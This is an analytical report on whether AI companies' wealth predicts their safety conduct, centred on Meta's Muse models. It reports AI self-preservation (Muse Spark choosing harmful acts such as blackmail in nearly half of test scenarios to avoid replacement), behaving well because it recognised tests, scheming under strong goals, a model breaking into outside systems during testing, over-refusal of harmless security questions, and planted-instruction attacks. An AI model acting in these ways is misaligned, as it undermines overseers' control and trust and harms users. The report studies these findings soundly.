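Two other ratings that include Meta had similar results. In SaferAI's 2025 ratings of written safety frameworks, rich companies and those that relied on investors had almost the same average score. AI Lab Watch also gave two rich companies, Meta and Google DeepMind, very different scores. Neither rating is fully independent of the institute's, because the institute used SaferAI's list of indicators to compare safety frameworks and AI Lab Watch's records of published research to help judge existential safety.

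Tests of how models behave depend less on anyone's opinion of the company. The grading sheets include results from four collections of tests:

- **HELM Safety**, from Stanford, covers violence, fraud, discrimination and similar harms.
- **AIR-Bench**, also on Stanford's site, measures how often a model refuses requests that break laws or company policies.
- **TrustLLM** covers truthfulness, privacy, fairness and other kinds of trustworthiness.
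- **The Center for AI Safety's dashboard** includes resistance to attack, lying under pressure and refusal of dangerous virology questions.

None of the four had a result for Muse Spark, so the rich group below contains only Google and Alibaba. DeepSeek is again left out.

| Test | Google and Alibaba | Five that need investors | The same without Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (higher is better) | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
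| AIR-Bench (higher is better) | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| TrustLLM (higher is better) | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Center for AI Safety (lower is better) | 57.0 | 49.6 | 44.7 |

The rich pair did slightly better on three of the tests and clearly worse on the fourth. Without Mistral, they lead only on HELM Safety, and that lead is doubtful because Google's average seems to leave out a zero on one of the five component tests, the one for social bias. The zero may only mean that the model answered in the wrong format, but including it would cut Google's average from 0.87 to 0.70 and put the rich pair behind.

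Tests that do include Meta's products are narrower, and two of their results do not correspond to company wealth. In Common Sense Media's tests of mental health support for teenagers, rich companies and companies that needed investors both failed. On sexual role-play with school-age characters, Meta differed from both Google and OpenAI.

### What the index can't separate from money

The index rewards companies for disclosing information, and even counts answering the institute's questionnaire as an indicator. The institute admits that it can't always distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, so a careful but secretive company would score badly. It also can't verify what companies report, so a company might score well by exaggerating its precautions.

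The gap between the groups stays small when the information-sharing domain is dropped. The other five letter grades, converted to numbers, average 1.14 for the rich group and 1.04 for the group that needs investors, excluding DeepSeek. This is only a partial check, because the remaining domains also depend on what companies choose to publish.

The institute is an advocate as well as an assessor. In its two-page summary, it says it wants to counter the rewards for putting profit before safety by "creating reputational pressure" on companies. One of its reviewers, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. This indicator probably had little effect on the ranking, since Z.ai's chief executive was the only leader of the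 nine companies who had signed. But a reader who thinks the institute exaggerates extreme risks has good reason to discount the existential safety grades.

Another indicator is partly circular as evidence on whether wealth improves safety conduct. It covers whether a company's legal structure lets it put safety ahead of "short-term financial pressures", which presupposes that such pressures are a danger. Anthropic has a long entry on its public-benefit status and its trust, while the entries for Meta and Google describe each only as a for-profit company. Reviewers who share the assumption may mark Meta down for its structure even if Zuckerberg's control already protects it from impatient shareholders.

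Country predicts the scores much better than funding does. The five companies with American owners average 1.78 and the other four average 0.64, and this division explains about half of the variation in the nine scores. Chinese law requires companies to complete filings and security assessments before release, but it requires little public disclosure of extreme risks. The institute gave reviewers a guide to Chinese rules to make the comparison fairer, but the institute can't grade documents that companies haven't published.

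Comparing companies from the same country reduces this problem. Alibaba and Z.ai are both Chinese, and their scores differ by only 0.01 even though Alibaba is rich and Z.ai needs investors. Among the American-owned companies, Google and Meta average 1.67, while Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI average 1.86. Neither comparison suggests that wealth helps, though both involve very few companies.

A company's founding purpose may also matter. Anthropic and OpenAI began with public commitments to making AI safe and beneficial, which attracted staff who cared about that goal. But a stated purpose doesn't guarantee safe conduct. xAI registered as a benefit corporation in 2023, with a legal purpose of doing good for society, and quietly dropped that status a year later.

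The three highest-scoring companies have also been the leading Western developers of the most capable models. They have had more dangerous abilities to test for and have received more attention from governments. *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that being ahead might also improve safety conduct, whatever a company's finances. A company that is behind may look careless partly because its weaker models gave it less reason to build a large testing programme.

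The companies also have different customers. Anthropic earns much of its revenue from businesses, which may leave if a model behaves badly, while Meta's chatbots mostly serve the public, including teenagers. A consumer product with a billion users will produce more incidents than a programming tool, even if both companies take equal care. Those extra incidents would lower Meta's grade for current harms, but they have little to do with whether Meta publishes its safety tests.

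### Google as the closest comparison

Google is the most useful company to compare with Meta because both are American, serve billions of people and earn most of their money from advertising. Founders also control both companies, with Larry Page and Sergey Brin holding about half of the shareholder votes at Google's parent, Alphabet. Yet Google DeepMind scored 2.01 and Meta 1.32, a gap of 0.69, which is about seventeen times the 0.04 gap between the rich group and the group that needs investors.

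Google got a higher grade than Meta in all six domains, so the difference doesn't come from a single scandal. Disclosure isn't the main cause either, because Google's lead only falls from 0.90 to 0.80 when information sharing is left out and the remaining letter grades are converted back to numbers.

Much of what Google did better than Meta was inexpensive. Google received credit in the grading sheets for signing the EU's code of practice and answering a detailed questionnaire on AI safety for the G7 group of rich democracies, and Meta did neither. Google also marks text and images from its models with a hidden pattern that helps identify them as AI-generated, while the institute found no marking for Meta's text.

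Support for outside researchers is an even clearer example. According to the grading sheets, Google DeepMind gives independent safety researchers between $5 million and $15 million a year, and its staff mentor newcomers to the field. The institute found no comparable grants or mentoring at Meta. Meta could have matched the top of Google's range with about three hours of its 2025 free cash flow. OpenAI, which was losing money, had promised $7.5 million to the UK AI Security Institute's fund for independent safety research.

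DeepMind's history may explain part of the difference. Google bought the research company in 2014 on terms that barred the use of its technology for military or surveillance purposes, so DeepMind's leaders were bargaining over the uses of AI before Meta had a language model to release. Google is also closer to the frontier than Meta, sells AI to businesses, and for years kept the weights of its best models private while Meta published its own.

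Reviewers complained that nobody outside Google's executive leadership clearly had the power to stop a release, and that the company had weakened its earlier commitments to pause. In February 2025, Google removed its public ban on AI for weapons and surveillance. It also settled lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers who had used chatbots from Character.AI, a start-up it had supported, although Google said that Character.AI designed and managed its own models. With a C, Google is also a counterexample to the sufficiency claim, though a milder one than Meta.

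## Meta's conduct before and after its spare cash shrank

Google's different history makes it an imperfect comparison for Meta. Comparing Meta in 2024 with Meta in 2026 avoids that problem. Zuckerberg controlled the votes and advertising funded the company in both years, but Meta had far less spare cash in 2026. If the pressure claim is right, Meta's safety conduct should have got worse in 2026, other things equal. Instead, Meta tested more for catastrophic risks and disclosed more about them, and its grade from the Future of Life Institute rose from an F to a D+.

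### Cash flow and safety events by quarter

The free cash flow figures below are in billions of dollars. Those for 2024 and 2025 are quarterly averages. The last figure is an estimate based on Meta's spending forecast and the assumption that operations bring in as much cash as in an average quarter earlier in the year.

| Period | Free cash flow | Main safety events |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 13.0 | Uplift studies for Llama 3.1; looser rules for chatbots |
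| 2025 | 10.9 | First safety framework; Llama 4 with a short model card; leak of the chatbot rules |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | 12.4 | Tests of Muse Spark; suspension of teenagers' access to AI companions |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | 0.8 | Framework version 2, without the promise to stop; Muse Spark and its preparedness report |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | −2.1 | Muse Spark 1.1 and its report; open weights for Muse Glimmer; the Muse agent and a security flaw |
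| Oct–Dec 2026 | About −17 to −27 | Muse Wonder with a model card; parental supervision in the Meta AI app |

Meta launched Muse Spark on April 8, so it must have done most of the testing between January and March, when free cash flow was still above its 2025 average. Managers already knew that cash would get tighter, because Meta had announced in January that it expected to spend much more.

Matching each model with the quarter before its launch gives a different result. Muse Spark followed a quarter with $12.4 billion of free cash flow, and its report has more than 150 pages. Muse Spark 1.1 followed a quarter with $0.8 billion, and its report has about 110. Muse Wonder followed a quarter of negative free cash flow and came out with only a model card. The documentation shrank with free cash flow, as the pressure claim predicts. This is weak evidence, because there are only three releases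 and an update needs less explanation than a new model, but it is a reason not to treat 2026 as a clear reversal of what the claim predicts.

### What Meta disclosed about Muse Spark

Muse Spark was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta kept the weights private and at first offered the model only through its own products. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated April 28, so outsiders apparently couldn't check the reasons for the launch until almost three weeks after it. The report covers safety in much more detail than anything Meta published on Llama.

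For chemical and biological weapons, Meta worked with the AI company Faculty on 44 tasks covering steps where someone trying to make or use such weapons would normally get stuck. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task, and an AI model marked the answers. If the answers averaged at least half the points, Meta counted them as possibly enabling an attacker.

A version of Muse Spark without the usual safety training reached that level on 30 of the 44 tasks, compared with 29 for the best of three open-weight models that Meta tested. Meta concluded that Muse Spark might substantially contribute to an attack, and rated its chemical and biological risk as high before safeguards.

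Under the first version of its safety framework, Meta could have argued that Muse Spark added almost nothing to what people could already download. Version 2 largely ruled out that argument, so the new wording may well have affected a real decision. But unlike with Llama 3.1 in 2024, Meta ran no trial with human participants, so it's hard to say how much Muse Spark would help an actual attacker.

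Meta rated the risk as moderate or lower once its safeguards were in place. The safeguards include refusing dangerous requests, detecting people who keep making them, and monitoring users' behaviour over time. Meta AI refused 98% of 501 prompts about dangerous biology, above the framework's example of 80%.

The table compares Muse Spark with three leading models of the time. All figures are percentages.

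| Test | Better | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of dangerous biology prompts | Higher | 98.0 | 75.4 | 95.4 | 59.2 |
| Honesty under pressure | Higher | 89.1 | 90.3 | 83.4 | 44.1 |
| Successful attacks seeking help with hacking | Lower | 9.0 | 59.0 | 31.7 | 32.8 |
| Successful attacks on general safety rules | Lower | 44.6 | 37.6 | 31.7 | 81.7 |
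| Successful attacks using planted instructions | Lower | 11.7 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Compliance with harmful multi-step tasks | Lower | 26.0 | 10.2 | 8.2 | 21.6 |
| Harmful acts to protect its goals or position | Lower | 47.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 51.4 |

The first row favors Meta because the company tested its own model's refusals in the finished product, with every safeguard on, but tested its rivals' models through developer interfaces, which lack some of the protections in those companies' apps. The other rows are fairer because they show Muse Spark without Meta's extra safeguards.

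Muse Spark did worst of the four on harmful multi-step tasks and on planted instructions, which an attacker might hide in an email or web page that the model reads. Meta replied that these weaknesses mattered little because Meta AI could not yet send emails or book appointments for users.

The last row comes from 234 invented office scenarios in which a model can protect its goals or avoid being replaced only by doing something harmful, such as blackmail. Muse Spark chose the harmful action in almost half of them, just within the 50% that version 2 gives as an example of an acceptable score. Meta adopted version 2 the day before the launch, so it may have known the model's score when it chose that number. To its credit, Meta published the score next to two rivals' scores, which were both zero.

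Meta's safeguards also made its product less useful. In its default mode, Meta AI refused 30% of harmless questions about computer security, compared with 11% for Muse Spark without the extra protections. A company that cared only about engagement would probably not have accepted the extra refusals.

### A model that recognised tests

Apollo Research, one of Meta's outside testers, found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had seen, meaning that the model often recognised when it was being tested. Muse Spark labelled scenarios "alignment tests", named Apollo in its reasoning, and wrote that it was choosing the well-behaved option because it was being checked. Such a model may behave worse with real users than in tests.

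Meta then used an AI classifier to search Muse Spark's written reasoning for suggestions that a task might be a test. The classifier found them in an average of 17.6% of samples on public benchmarks, compared with 1.0% on Meta's unpublished tests. Muse Spark's training data may have included material about the public benchmarks, or Meta's tests may have been more realistic.

Meta reported that awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. That figure is too reassuring, because the 20 include some evaluations in which the model showed no awareness, so there was nothing to compare. The detailed analysis covers ten evaluations, three of which showed a statistically significant difference.

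One of the three tested whether the model would decline to answer when it lacked the necessary information. The model correctly declined in 86% of the 100 cases where it voiced suspicion that it was being tested, but in only 56% of the other 1,080. As Meta acknowledged, this doesn't prove that suspicion caused the better behaviour. A question with an obvious gap may both look more like a test and be easier to decline. But the classifier could also have missed some cases of suspicion, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

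Muse Spark showed almost no awareness of being tested in the tests of dangerous abilities that informed the launch decision. This is reassuring, because a model that recognised those tests could hide what it can do. Apollo's other results showed that Muse Spark rarely schemed against its developer in realistic settings, but did so much more often when given a strong goal and favourable conditions.

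### Later Muse models and incidents

Meta promised further reports if it released versions of Muse Spark that might carry different risks. It kept that promise with the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers a version that coordinates several AI agents to reason about hard questions. Meta gave this version the same risk ratings as the original.

Muse Spark 1.1 followed in July, and outside developers could now build it into their own products. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) describes a large increase in hacking ability, with the model solving 92.9% of the puzzles in a public benchmark, up from 65.4%. Meta could no longer rule out a high cyber risk before safeguards, as was already the case for chemical and biological weapons. With safeguards, Meta again rated all the risks as moderate or lower.

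Many of the weaknesses from April had almost disappeared in Muse Spark 1.1. Attacks using planted instructions succeeded 0.7% of the time, down from 11.9% when Meta retested the original model. The rate of harmful acts in the office scenarios fell from 47.7% to 1.1%. That may be partly because the new model was better at recognizing a well-known public test, since its score on a test of situational awareness also rose, from 29% to 55%. The fall in harmful acts is too large to dismiss, but Meta's own findings in April are a reason to be cautious about it.

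In August, Meta published the weights of a small model. Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates the model's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. Other developers have already altered the model, as arpecious did in *Optime 30B*.

Also in August, Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into an outside company's systems during a contractor's cybersecurity test. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) attributes the break-in to a misconfiguration by the contractor.

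On September 8, Meta launched the Muse agent, which can read a user's email and calendar and act on their behalf. Sheasha (2026) wrote in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that most of the work on the project went into making the agent operate more safely. Because Meta's engineers assumed that an attacker might take over the agent, they gave each user a separate virtual computer, kept the user's real passwords away from the agent, and sent its outside communications through a checkpoint it can't override. Meta also offered the public up to $300,000 for reporting a flaw.

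These precautions had at least one serious gap. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reported a flaw that could have given a user access to sensitive internal Meta databases. Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026) describes what appears to be the same flaw. Meta first gave it the third-highest severity level and later strengthened its safety warning for Muse. Finding the flaw before launch was good, but the last-minute rush to fix it suggests that Meta was working to a fixed date.

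Muse Wonder came out on October 12. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model card covers the same three kinds of catastrophic risk as the earlier reports. Meta again could not rule out a high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, and with safeguards it rated the remaining risks moderate or lower. It called Muse Wonder its "most aligned model to date" and promised a full report with more safety evaluations "soon".

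That report does not appear to have come out by December 5, nearly eight weeks after the launch. Meta took 20 days to publish the one for Muse Spark. A more capable model takes longer to evaluate, which could explain the delay. But Meta had already decided that Muse Wonder was safe enough to sell, so it should have had most of the evidence in October.

### Explanations other than money

Several other things changed at Meta between Llama 4 and Muse Spark, and any of them could have outweighed the effect of having less spare cash. Each would lead to a different pattern of improvement.

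New disclosure laws could explain why Meta published its first preparedness report, since California's law took effect three months earlier. But the report ran to 150 pages and included several embarrassing results, which is more than a company that was only complying would publish. Meta's summary of its training data, which European law requires, looks more like simple compliance. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* still cited the Llama 4 model card for where Meta got its data. AIAL, an Irish research group, reviewed the later summary in *Muse Spark* (2026) and gave it 72 out of 100 for transparency but only 48 for usefulness.

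**New leadership and staff.** The change in leadership fits some of the changes in Meta's conduct but doesn't explain why conduct improved in some ways and not others. Alexandr Wang took charge of Meta's AI work in June 2025, and Fortune (2026) reported that his team rebuilt its methods over nine months before launching Muse Spark. As one would expect under new leaders, conduct changed sharply with that first new model, and Meta gained new outside partners. Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes the start of its work with Meta, and the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* reports that Meta used a test developed partly by Scale AI, Wang's former company. But the same leaders dropped the promise to stop development and launched Muse Wonder without a full report.

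Meta may have tested its newer models more thoroughly because they were more capable. It had less reason to test Llama 4 thoroughly if the model could do little damage. On five tasks in computational biology, Llama 4 Maverick averaged 18 points out of 100 and Muse Spark averaged 46. If that was the reason, Meta should have taken each risk more seriously as its models approached the threshold for it, as it did with biology in April and hacking in July. But Muse Wonder, the most capable of all, should then also have received the fullest report.

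Demand from paying customers could explain some of Meta's safety work. A business that connects a model to its email will care a great deal about planted instructions, and Meta fixed most of the model's vulnerability to them in the version it offered to developers. Refusals of harmless questions about hacking also fell from 11% to 6%. Customer demand doesn't easily explain the April report, because Meta was not yet selling access to Muse Spark. Customers also have little reason to ask whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

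**The chatbot scandal.** The leak in August 2025 and the lawsuits explain Meta's new protections for teenagers fairly well. They explain the preparedness reports less well, because one would expect reports prompted by the scandal to give detailed results on child safety. Meta said in April that it had tested Muse Spark against its policies on child safety violations, but its report gave no quantitative results for those policies.

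More capable models and the new laws together probably account for most of the growth in catastrophic-risk testing, and the new staff may explain why the reports were so detailed. Since all these changes came within about a year, the comparison can't isolate the effect of cash. Suppose the other changes improved Meta's conduct by 10 units and tighter cash worsened it by 2. Outsiders would see an improvement of 8 and might wrongly conclude that cash had no effect, or even that losing it had helped. The comparison therefore doesn't refute the pressure claim, but tighter cash probably had a smaller effect on catastrophic-risk testing than the other changes combined.

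### Whether closed weights were a safety choice

Keeping Muse Spark's weights private was probably Meta's most important precaution. The safeguards behind the model's moderate rating depend on Meta running it. Meta also didn't test malicious retraining, because it said users would not have the weights. By that reasoning, Meta had not shown that publishing the weights would be safe.

Meta's release decisions fit both a safety policy and a commercial one. Meta kept Muse Spark closed when it judged the risk to be high before safeguards, and opened Muse Glimmer, which had a lower rating for biology. A company protecting its sales would also give away a small model to attract developers and charge for its best one. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes a model available through Meta's developer service and coding product, with subscribers getting first access in the Muse agent. Zuckerberg's 2024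 argument that openness cost Meta nothing because it didn't sell access to models no longer applies.

Meta's handling of Muse Spark 1.2 could help show whether it kept Muse Spark closed mainly for safety or for commercial reasons. In August it planned to publish the weights of 1.2, although the previous version might have posed a high risk in two areas without safeguards. If safety was the main reason, Meta would need strong evidence that 1.2 was safe even with its safeguards removed. A commercial motive would make the plan easier to understand, because an older model is worth less once customers can buy Muse Wonder.

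Meta's decision on Muse Wonder's weights will also determine how it files the model in Europe, which gives the company a third thing to consider (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*).

Tighter cash may have made Meta's conduct safer in two respects, which complicates the financial-pressure hypothesis. A company that needs AI revenue to help pay for its data centres has a good reason to keep its weights private and to fix the faults that would drive customers away. But the chatbots show that the need for revenue can also make conduct less safe, so the effect probably depends on who is paying and what they want.

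### How much pressure Meta was under

Until October 2026, Meta's negative free cash flow probably put little pressure on its safety work. The third-quarter shortfall was small compared with the $90.3 billion in cash and securities that Meta held at the end of June, and the company was still very profitable.

In 2023, Meta's advertising safety staff had to limit their use of computers because other projects needed them. The data centres that used up Meta's cash in 2026 provide more computing power, which safety testers also need. If the testers lacked computing power, they could have gained resources even as Meta's free cash flow fell, provided that managers let them use the new data centres.

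A defender of the pressure claim can fairly reply that budgets tighten long before a company runs out of money. Once executives promise investors that a huge investment will pay off, delaying a model becomes more awkward. This might explain the rush before the Muse agent's launch and the missing report on Muse Wonder, although competition would explain both equally well.

Money is likely to be much tighter at Meta in the last quarter of 2026. With a shortfall of around $20 billion a quarter, its June holdings would last little more than a year without new borrowing or share sales. Models that Meta evaluates during these months will therefore test the pressure claim better than Muse Spark did, especially if the laws and leadership stay the same.
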